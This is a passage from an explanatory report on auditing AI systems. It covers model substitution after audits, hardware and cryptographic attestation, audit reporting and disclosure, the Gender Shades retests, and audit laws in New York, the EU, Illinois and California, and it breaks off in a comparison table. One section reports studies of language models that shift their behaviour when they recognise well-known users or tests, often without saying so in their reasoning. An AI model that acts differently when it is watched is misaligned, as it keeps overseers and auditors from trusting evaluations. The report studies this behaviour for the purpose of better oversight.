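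B is the number of cases the auditor checks, and s_max is the size of the larger group. N is the number of decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, namely all rejections in the favoured group and all acceptances in the other.

If two groups of 5,000 people have selection rates of 50% and 45%, the favoured group has 2,500 rejected people and the other has 2,250 accepted people, so N is 4,750. If the auditor checks 400 people, the gap can grow by (4,750 − 400) / 5,000, or 87 percentage points. With 2,000 checked, it can still grow by 55 points. The bound reaches zero only when the auditor checks 4,750 people, almost half of the total, and it already assumes that the auditor chooses the most useful people to check. An auditor who also needs the sample to represent the whole population has less freedom to choose, so the company has more room to widen the gap.

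A random sample of a few hundred people can still give a fair estimate of the gap in the system that answered the audit. The result concerns a different system that the company substitutes afterwards, and it depends on extreme assumptions, including that the company would deploy any model at all, even one that memorises the audited cases and rejects almost everyone else in one group. Rejected applicants would soon notice that. When Verma and colleagues limited the company to two common types of model, the gap grew by less than the formula allows, but larger audits still didn't remove the problem.

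A certificate based on a single round of queries can't guarantee anything about later decisions. To cover those, an auditor has to query the system again without warning or ensure that the company keeps using the model it presented for the audit.

### Proofs and secure hardware

Secure hardware can link the answers an auditor tests to the answers customers receive. The company runs the model in a protected part of a processor, called a trusted execution environment. The hardware issues a report that identifies the exact weights and software, and the company's server signs each answer with a key linked to that report. An auditor can record the report during the audit, and anyone can later check that a customer's answer came from the same configuration, because any change to the configuration produces a different report.

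A zero-knowledge proof achieves something similar with mathematics. The company first publishes a hash of its model, which commits the company to specific weights without revealing them. With each answer, it then supplies a proof that the answer came from that model. The auditor can verify the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the company's hardware.

| | Secure hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
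|---|---|---|
| What it certifies | This configuration produced this answer | The model with this hash produced this answer |
| Main cost | Suitable processors, engineering work and a system for managing keys | Computing time for every proof |
| What the auditor still has to trust | The manufacturer, and the company's initial set-up | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof |

Ristea and Mavroudis wrote in May 2026 that AI did not yet have the systems needed to manage the keys on a commercial scale. Proofs have been even less practical for large models. Gao, Liang and Guestrin cite a 2022 method that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model with 68 million weights, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3.3 70B has. That figure is old, and cryptographers are working on faster methods. A company might be able to give an auditor occasional proofs long before it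 could provide one with every chatbot reply.

Both methods need the company's cooperation, so outside researchers can't impose them. They show only that the model in use is the one that was audited, not that it is fair. A company could prove that its audited hiring tool scored every applicant and still hide women's applications on page four of the results. Secure hardware would also register every routine change, and a service that runs dozens of configurations under one name would produce dozens of reports. Somebody would have to decide which changes are large enough to require a new audit.

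### Models that respond to the tester

Even if a company proves that it serves exactly the audited weights, the model may still respond differently to an auditor than to other users. Language models often receive clues about who is using them. For instance, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code can give the model the email address of the user's account.

In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues of what models do with this information. The researchers gave Claude 280 user identities, divided equally among well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. The tasks had nothing to do with the user. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers and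 respond to borderline harmful requests.

The average differences were small. When the user appeared to be a well-known AI figure, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident of solving a problem. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. The invented colleagues produced smaller shifts in the same direction. Some individuals had a much larger effect. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. When the user appeared to be the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to treat such a request as suspicious.

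The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered the confidence of 22 models, and for 16 of them the effect was too large to put down to chance. The shifts were not obviously harmful in these tasks, but an evaluator who has a well-known name or logs in with an AI company's email address may see slightly different behaviour from what the public sees. Tests that use only invented names miss anything a model does only for real people it recognises. Auditors can run part of each test under several identities, including ordinary ones, and report any difference.

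Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably reveal the effect. In the main experiment, the user's identity came up in the reasoning in 0.84% of trials and the possibility of a test in 1.5%, although the researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning. References to the user were more common in the reasoning of some older models, at 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for GLM-4.6, compared with less than 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 63%, was an exception among recent models.

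*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how well people can audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. It also describes how advances in AI could make all three harder.

Developers also struggle to tell whether a model has recognised a test. Anthropic says in a post on its Alignment Science Blog that it chose its main examples of bad behaviour from conversations in which the model did not say it was being tested, but that this is far from enough. Tools that read a model's activations can sometimes reveal when a model recognises a test without saying so, as they did with Claude Opus 4.6, but auditing games have shown that auditors easily misread such clues.

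### Sampling real use

The remaining option is to look at what the model does for real users. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that nobody should trust test environments alone, and that auditors need to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and took part in its study, is not convinced that having people review random conversations is the answer, because "it doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". He also said researchers don't yet know how to solve the problem of models that adapt to their users.

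Chiodo's proposal is the more direct way to check an audit that has already taken place. If a model refused 98% of dangerous requests in the audit but only 90% of similar ones from customers, the audit overstated how often the model refuses them in real use. Steinhardt's objection is strongest for rare and serious faults. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, an auditor would have to sample about 300,000 conversations, and somebody may already have been harmed. The sample would also contain private conversations, so the company would have to remove personal details without removing the clues that affect the model's behaviour.

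Auditors can partly combine the two approaches by taking real requests from customers of an earlier model and running them on the new one before its release. The requests would look natural, and the auditor could make some of them more dangerous to see how the model responds. Requests written for an older model won't cover everything people try with a more capable one, so the auditor would still need to sample real use after the release.

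## Publishing findings and getting faults fixed

Even if an auditor has good reason to trust a system's test answers, readers outside the audit need enough detail to judge the result. The findings also have to reach someone who can fix the fault.

### What a usable report contains

Suppose an auditor reports on the hiring tool that puts 100 of 800 applicants on its first page. The main entries might be:

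| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Version 3.2 of the ranking model and its results page, January to March. Excludes interviews and any comparison by race |
| Access received | All scores and the recruiters' contact records. The employer refused to show the ranking code |
| Methods | Compared the shares of men and women on the first page, using conditions set before the test |
| Evidence | 60 of 400 men and 40 of 400 women reached the first page, and recruiters contacted almost nobody else |
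| Confidence | Impact ratio 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.97. The auditor took it on trust that the contact records were complete |
| Conclusion | Fail: the employer could not justify counting "suitable" as the positive outcome |
| Dissent | The employer maintains that "suitable" is the right outcome, which gives a ratio of 0.83 |
| Withheld | Applicants' names and the scoring formula, at the employer's request |

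Without the access entry, a reader might assume that the auditor had inspected the code and found nothing wrong. The upper end of the interval is above 0.8, so there is some doubt about whether the tool breaks the four-fifths rule. That doubt doesn't affect the fail, which is based on the employer's choice of outcome.

Brundage and colleagues would add the reasons for each exclusion and recommendations for repair. They want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors in a draft, and they want any remaining objections included in the final record. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think the auditor should draw an adverse inference. Similarly, financial auditors qualify their opinion or decline to give one when they can't get enough evidence.

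In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a standard checklist for this kind of information, which auditors can publish separately or include in an existing report. They scored how fully 20 reports on frontier models, published from 2023 to early 2025, covered the items on the list, with 0 for missing information and 2 for thorough information.

| Item | Average score |
|---|---|
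| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Reasons for their choices | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection, payment and conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

Only seven of the 20 reports gave any information about access or resources. Three covered selection, payment or conflicts of interest, and these mostly described the people hired to provide a human baseline for the tests. No report explained what would make its findings obsolete. The seven reports from outside organisations all scored zero on conflicts of interest, no better than the 13 from developers.

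The scores measure the reporting, not the quality of the work, so a report could earn full marks by explaining why nobody had reviewed it. Evaluators had little guidance on what to disclose. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight called for disclosures about selection and payment, and two for disclosures about access. METR's 2026 report on its work at OpenAI was much more informative on these points, listing the time, data and computing power METR received.

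### When a conclusion expires

If the employer retrains its ranking model in April, the auditor's figures for the old model may be wrong for the new one. A conclusion can also become outdated without any change to the software, for example if recruiters start reading the second page of results.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to attach validity conditions to each certificate, meaning the facts that must stay the same for the conclusion to hold, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way users reach the system. The auditor also defines how large a change would require a new review. If a condition no longer holds, the auditor flags or downgrades the certificate until that review is complete. Similarly, an aviation company that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its approval.

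For the hiring tool, the checks might be:

- a yearly review of who is responsible for bias and whether that person can change the product
- an event-triggered review before the employer introduces a new model or results page, or after a serious complaint
- a program that calculates the impact ratio every month

The monthly program needs a carefully chosen alarm. Suppose the true selection rates are 15% for men and 13% for women, a ratio of 0.87, and the alarm goes off whenever a month's ratio is below 0.8. With 400 men and 400 women applying each month, chance alone would set it off about one month in three. Using a year of data would cut the false-alarm rate to about 6%, but a new fault could go unnoticed for months. It would be better to treat one low month as a reason to look at the records, and to suspend the certificate only if later months confirm the problem.

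Language models are harder to monitor because companies update them often and their behaviour may change gradually. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no agreement on how much change should trigger recertification. One option is to base that threshold on the model's behaviour. The auditor could rerun a private set of requests every week and start a review if the model's refusal rate moves outside an agreed range.

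### Retesting the companies in Gender Shades

The best-known evidence that publishing an audit leads to repairs concerns the face-analysis products audited in Gender Shades. On 19 December 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru sent Microsoft, IBM and Face++ a version of their paper without the companies' names. The results and the names became public on 9 February 2018.

All three companies released new versions of their products. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested these versions on the same portraits in August 2018, along with products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. None of the companies had received the portraits in the meantime. These are the shares of faces that each product labelled with the wrong gender:

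| Company | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, August 2018 | Days from private notice to new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 189 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% | 190 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 66 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% | – |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% | – |

The three named companies also reduced their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so they did not have to give up overall accuracy to improve results for darker-skinned women. In 2018, Amazon and Kairos had error rates similar to those of the named companies a year earlier.

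Publicity probably contributed to the repairs. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, and naming several competitors at once gave each a reason not to be the last to improve. But the re-test can't show how much of the improvement was due to publicity, because the named companies weren't chosen at random and there are no 2017 figures for Amazon or Kairos, which may have improved without being named.

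The named companies also received a private warning and a precise description of the fault. IBM released its new version two weeks after the results became public, so its engineers had probably started work during the seven weeks before publication. They may have wanted to fix the fault for its own sake or to pre-empt bad press.

Companies' own reports of their repairs need checking. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, compared with 17.0% in the re-test. IBM counted only answers for which the software gave a confidence score above 99%.

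The improvement was also limited to one task. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested how well 189 face-recognition algorithms could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for White faces. Fixing a fault can also cause new harm. To make its training data more diverse, IBM collected photographs from the website Flickr, whose users had not agreed to have their pictures in a face-recognition dataset.

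### Full, redacted or confidential

Buolamwini and Gebru could publish the error rates they measured without helping anyone attack the products. Auditors who find a jailbreak or a way to steal a model's weights have to be more careful about who sees the details.

| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Customers and the people affected can respond, and other researchers can check the work | It may reveal attack methods, trade secrets or personal data |
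| Public summary, with the full report for the board and sometimes a regulator | Outsiders learn the conclusion without seeing dangerous details | Readers can't judge the evidence that the company or auditor removed |
| Confidential report to a regulator | The regulator can see sensitive evidence and may be able to order a repair | The public can't tell whether the regulator did anything |

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators be as open as possible, except about dangerous test data, attack methods and test questions that future models might learn from. Evaluators can give details of an attack to the developer and trusted government bodies, and tell the public how they built the test. ISED suggests withholding a large share of the test questions, which also helps evaluators detect leakage.

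When a company publishes only a summary, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to confirm that the summary is fair and an arbitrator to settle disputes about redactions. Both safeguards would have helped in METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI, where the company could remove almost any non-public information.

For a hiring tool, auditors should normally publish everything except personal data, because applicants and employers can use the results and criminals gain little from them. Publishing only a summary is more suitable when the full report describes how to misuse a powerful model. Showing a report only to a regulator is hardest to justify if the regulator can't act on it, because the company then faces neither an order nor public pressure. But a short delay in publication can be useful while the company repairs a dangerous fault.

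### Telling the company first

In software security, this period of secrecy is part of a procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher reports a security hole privately to the software's maker, allows enough time for a repair and then publishes it. The prospect of publication discourages the company from ignoring the report. A public catalogue gives known holes standard identifiers, so organisations can check whether their software is affected. Buolamwini and Gebru followed a similar procedure, giving the companies seven weeks' notice.

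Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, want to adapt the procedure for disclosing security holes because many AI faults are of other kinds. People expect a spam filter to make some mistakes, so a report of one missed email is of little use, while a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable. Bias is harder to establish because a few striking examples may be misleading, and a company can reject a valid complaint by citing statistics that outsiders cannot check.

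Cattell and colleagues propose that a developer first publish what its model is for and where its limits are. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside that stated purpose and scope. An automated process helps to reproduce reported flaws, and an independent panel settles disputes between the reporter and the company. Developers might define the purpose narrowly to avoid complaints, so the proposal extends the scope to common uses that the developer had not foreseen. If many employers used a general chatbot to rank CVs, for example, its developer could no longer dismiss evidence of hiring bias by calling the chatbot a writing assistant.

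At the 2024 workshop reported by Stanford HAI, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said he had clear rules for disclosing faults when he tested ordinary software, but not for AI. If a model has a fault, every company that has built a product on it may need to know, and it isn't clear whom a researcher should tell.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even though the same attack can work on several companies' models. Their own form has six required questions and can send one report to all the developers, security agencies and databases the user selects. It doesn't store the reports centrally, because a collection of unrepaired flaws would attract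 attackers. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### Who has to act

Someone who receives a report may still have no duty to act on it. Deb Raji, one of the two researchers behind the Gender Shades re-test, told the same workshop that audited parties face little accountability.

Responsibility for fixing a fault should depend on who can make the change. A developer can retrain a model, while the organisation using it can change the threshold or stop using the model. Each may blame the other. When Amazon's software falsely matched members of Congress, the company pointed to a threshold that its customers can change.

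Auditors and companies can prevent some of these disputes by agreeing before testing on who must respond to each kind of failure, by when, and who will test the repair. For serious faults, the agreement can require the company to suspend the system until it passes.

Without such an agreement or a legal duty, a company can repair the fault, dispute the finding or ignore it. Its choice probably depends on how much the fault harms its sales or reputation or adds to its legal risk. Civil rights groups and politicians cited Gender Shades in letters calling for limits on police use of face recognition, but the largest American sellers made their main concessions only in June 2020, during nationwide protests for racial equality. IBM left the market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let police use its product until there was a federal law.

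Auditors can rarely count on public pressure of that kind. A fault that affects a small group of job applicants may never reach the news, and those applicants usually have no contract with the developer. Large customers have more influence. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audit requirements when they buy frontier AI. A government could also withhold payment until the developer fixes serious faults. Developers that don't sell to such customers may have no duty to fix a fault unless the law requires it.

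## Laws that make audits compulsory, and their results

A company can usually refuse an audit or ignore its findings. Legislators have begun to remove that choice, starting with hiring software in New York City. The city's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms, so researchers have had the most time to study its results.

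### What New York employers must do

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers and employment agencies may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. They must post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates in the city that they use such a tool. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, notes that employers don't have to offer one unless another law requires it.

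The companies that build the tools have no duties under the law, partly because a city has little power over developers based elsewhere. An employer may therefore be responsible for software whose data and workings it cannot inspect.

Auditors normally calculate the required impact ratios from records of the tool's past use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules leave much else to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

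If the tool gives candidates a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An earlier version of the rules compared average scores. *Local Law 144* (2023), a paper on these two measures, argues that neither can reliably detect bias, because both miss differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women:

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
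|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median score | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Among the 20 highest scores | 17 | 3 | 0.18 |

The employer publishes a perfect ratio of 1.00, but if it interviews only the 20 highest scorers, men are nearly six times as likely as women to get an interview.

Because the law sets no pass mark, its effect depends on publicity. Publishing the results was meant to make applicants avoid employers with biased tools and make employers look for better tools. But other discrimination laws still apply, so an employer that publishes a low ratio also gives evidence to federal regulators and to anyone who wants to sue.

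### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For the study *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the required audit reports and notices to candidates in October and November 2023, as if they were looking for a job. They covered 391 employers and spent up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the results and asked employers for corrections. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. Only 11 employers had posted both documents.

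The study may have missed some notices, because employers can send them to applicants directly. Most of the employers came from a list of organisations that had hired Cornell graduates, so the figures are weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

A typical report was a PDF that named the auditor, the employer and the software company, then gave tables of rates and ratios with hardly any explanation. Together the reports contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Taken at face value, this means hiring tools in New York almost never fail the four-fifths rule.

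There are good reasons to doubt it. In interviews for a companion study, people who work in auditing said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market break the rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took its report down before the Cornell study began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not reply when the researchers asked.

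Some results are missing from the published reports too. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because a ratio based on a handful of people can be badly wrong. Employers omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups. The firm Holistic AI gave no ratios by race or ethnicity in its audit of the property company Lendlease. Combining data from several employers that use the same tool, which the rules allow, would make some of these groups large enough to measure.

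### Why a missing audit proves little

The 373 employers without a published audit had not necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer may therefore need an audit when another using the same software does not. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this definition, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision.

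An employer with no audit on its website might therefore:

- use no such tool
- use one but not know about the law
- have decided that its tool is exempt
- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit and be keeping the result private
- have posted the audit where nobody can find it

The researchers call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that have complied, but they can't tell how many of the others should have. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but kept them out of its New York hiring to comply, so the law changed its behaviour without producing an audit.

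The same uncertainty makes publicity a weaker penalty. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 looks worse than a competitor that publishes nothing, even if both use the same tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation at the highest rate would cost $547,500 over a year. Because a discrimination case can cost much more, a lawyer could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to publish.

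The city could reduce the problem by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses software to rank or screen candidates, and to explain any exemption it claims. An inspector would then have a list of claims to check.

### What the auditors saw

*Auditing Work* (2024) is based on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Most supported the law's aim but thought the law worked badly. One called it "the first pancake", which always comes out wrong but has to come before the others. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said software vendors and large employers had lobbied for its narrow definition of a covered tool.

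Many auditors struggled to get data. The employer hires the auditor, but the vendor often holds the records and can refuse to share them or cite a nondisclosure agreement. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process and said his firm had to be aggressive to get what it needed.

The data auditors received were not always sound. One auditor said the city gave so little guidance on choosing a sample that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick records with "stellar results". The rules forbid guessing a candidate's race or sex, but some auditors still inferred them from names. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the national population is roughly half female. If an auditor then assigned a gender to each candidate at random, the impact ratio would be close to 1 however biased the tool was. *What we learned while automating bias detection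 in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) also lists data reliability among the challenges of building software to do the required calculations.

Interviewees also disagreed about what makes an auditor independent. The law rules out anyone with a financial stake in the employer or the tool, but some employers had their own staff do early audits, arguing that another department was independent enough. Some outside auditors worked for existing clients or also sold them advice, which American law largely forbids financial auditors to do. One auditor defended working closely with clients, saying it improved their data and therefore the audit. Others gave advice but refused to call themselves auditors.

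As a useful side effect, the audits led some companies to document their AI systems in one place for the first time and gave staff outside the engineering team a reason to ask questions. Applicants may eventually benefit from this, though it isn't the benefit the law was meant to provide.

### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, over the law's first two years. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcement and mostly waits for complaints. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,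 NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer in question.

The department had also looked at 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. As with the back-checks in Gujarat, a second look at the same cases found much that the first had missed. All of these companies had published something, so the comparison doesn't cover those that hadn't.

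The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all 17 of the Comptroller's cases. Relying on complaints leaves a serious gap, because rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved in the decision.

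Enforcement may become stricter. The law firm WilmerHale's warning to its clients, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), describes the city department responsible for enforcement as having more money, more staff and a new research division. Sam Levine, its commissioner since early 2026, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now, though the department's recent initiatives focus more on pricing and subscriptions.

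### Yearly audits of Europe's largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids New York's problem of scope. Its audit duty applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission designates each one by name. Everyone knows which companies must be audited, so a missing audit is a visible breach.

Each year, an auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. The audit covers recommendation algorithms as one source of these risks. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to report how it will make them or justify not doing so. The company must publish the audit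 report within three months of receiving it, but may remove confidential information. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

The platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024. EY audited Meta and Google, the consulting firm FTI audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. An auditor must not have sold the company related services in the preceding year, work for it for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. These rules are much stricter than New York's, but the platform still chooses its auditor.

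A few months before those reports appeared, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, warned that traditional audit firms could weaken the Act. They expected such firms to reduce difficult questions to standard procedures, and feared that subcontracting, tight timetables and the firms' other lines of business would make the audits less rigorous. This risk is greater because the Act doesn't specify how a platform should assess its algorithms. An accountant can confirm that a platform carried out and documented a risk assessment much more easily than that the assessment was right about, say, a video feed's effect on teenagers.

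The Act supplements hired auditors with other checks. Terzis and colleagues point to "vetted researchers", independent academics, not chosen by the platforms, who can ask a regulator to obtain a platform's data for a particular study of systemic risk. The Commission also runs its own investigations. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and its treatment of researchers who wanted data. That investigation began in December 2023, before any platform had published an audit.

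### Where the EU AI Act accepts self-assessment

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk AI system goes on the European market. This is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data, documentation and human oversight. For most of the uses listed in the Act, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the provider carries out the check itself. It reviews its own quality management and technical documentation, then signs a declaration that the system conforms. A tool like the one pymetrics sells could therefore reach European employers without any outsider examining it.

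An outside check is necessary in two main situations:

- **Biometric systems**, such as those that identify people by their faces, when the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards. These are technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to meet the Act's requirements. A provider that has applied them in full may assess itself.
- **AI in products that already need outside approval**, such as many medical devices. The product's existing assessor also checks the AI.

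The assessor is usually a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has approved to do this work. Much of the work is reviewing documents, but the body can also examine the training and test data and, if other checks are not enough, the trained model. Developers of general-purpose models don't go through this procedure, but those with the most capable models must evaluate and reduce serious risks. The Commission can run its own evaluations or appoint independent experts to do so.

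The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, set August 2026 as the start date for the rules on listed high-risk uses and August 2027 for those on AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the harmonised standards were late. Without these standards, a company that does its own assessment must also decide what level of accuracy is "appropriate".

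### Illinois and the frontier developers

None of these laws requires a yearly outside audit of the companies that build frontier models. Illinois was the first American state to require one. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and only five senators and no House members voted against it, according to the Daily Herald. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, although the Trump administration strongly opposes such state laws.

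The audit duty starts a year later, on 1 January 2028. It applies to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces "catastrophic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons such as biological weapons; a model carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or a model escaping human control.

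Each year an outside auditor determines whether the company has "substantially complied" with the Act's rules on the framework. One of these rules requires the company to follow its own framework, so the company writes many of the audit criteria. A company with a vague framework could therefore pass more easily than one with a strict one. The auditor can recommend improvements, but the Act doesn't require the company to make them. The audit doesn't cover bias or any other harm below the catastrophic threshold.

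The Act gives auditors much more access than Local Law 144 does. They have a right to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The company may require auditors to read the materials on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act doesn't mention interviewing staff or testing models. An auditor who wanted to do either would have to argue that "materials" covers it or negotiate for it, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI.

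The Act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, and the Act sets no cooling-off period or limit on how long the relationship can last.

The report must include the auditors' names, conflicts of interest and methods, and the kinds of information they reviewed. Evaluators of frontier models have often left these details out. The report must also include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.

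Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must explain the redactions as far as secrecy allows. Both authorities can ask to see the report, but the Act still lets the company keep its permitted redactions. An official who suspects a company has hidden a bad finding might therefore need other legal powers to read it.

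A company that skips the audit, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so a fine alone is unlikely to stop a profitable launch, and a public lawsuit over catastrophic risk would probably worry the company more.

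### California and Virginia start with the auditors

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about auditors. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text of the first, which requires a state agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The agency must consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also develop procedures for suspending an organisation over matters such as a conflict of interest, a misleading report or poor cybersecurity.

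The law doesn't require anyone to hire one of these organisations. An earlier draft, described by the California Assembly, would have created a commission to write standards for the assessments, with a minimum level based on legal requirements and an advanced level based on best practice. The enacted version has no such commission and concentrates on who is fit to audit, leaving the content of an audit much more open.

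The second law, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Only registered auditors may offer or conduct an AI audit, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is not neutral, since it campaigns for such laws and testified in favour of such a system.

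A ban on unregistered auditors should keep out some incompetent firms, but its effect on independent research depends on how the law defines an audit. SB 813 covers audits done on behalf of someone else to assess whether a company's controls comply with state law. A similar definition in AB 1405 would leave academics and journalists free to test systems for themselves, while a broad one could make work like ProPublica's study of COMPAS an offence.

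Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

### The federal bill OpenAI supports

In September 2026, Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan bill that would require the largest AI companies to submit their language models to independent audits. On 15 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told lawmakers that the company supported parts of the bill, including the audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment.

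A single national rule may appeal partly because it would spare companies from following a different one in each state. Illinois has already prepared for one by letting its state agency designate a federal law that requires equivalent incident reports and independent audits. A developer that complies with that federal law then counts as complying with the state's.

### The laws side by side

| Law | Auditor | Criteria | Access | Publication | Maximum penalty |
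|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Independent auditor hired by the employer | Impact ratios, with no pass mark | Not specified | Summary on the employer's website | $1,500 per violation per day |
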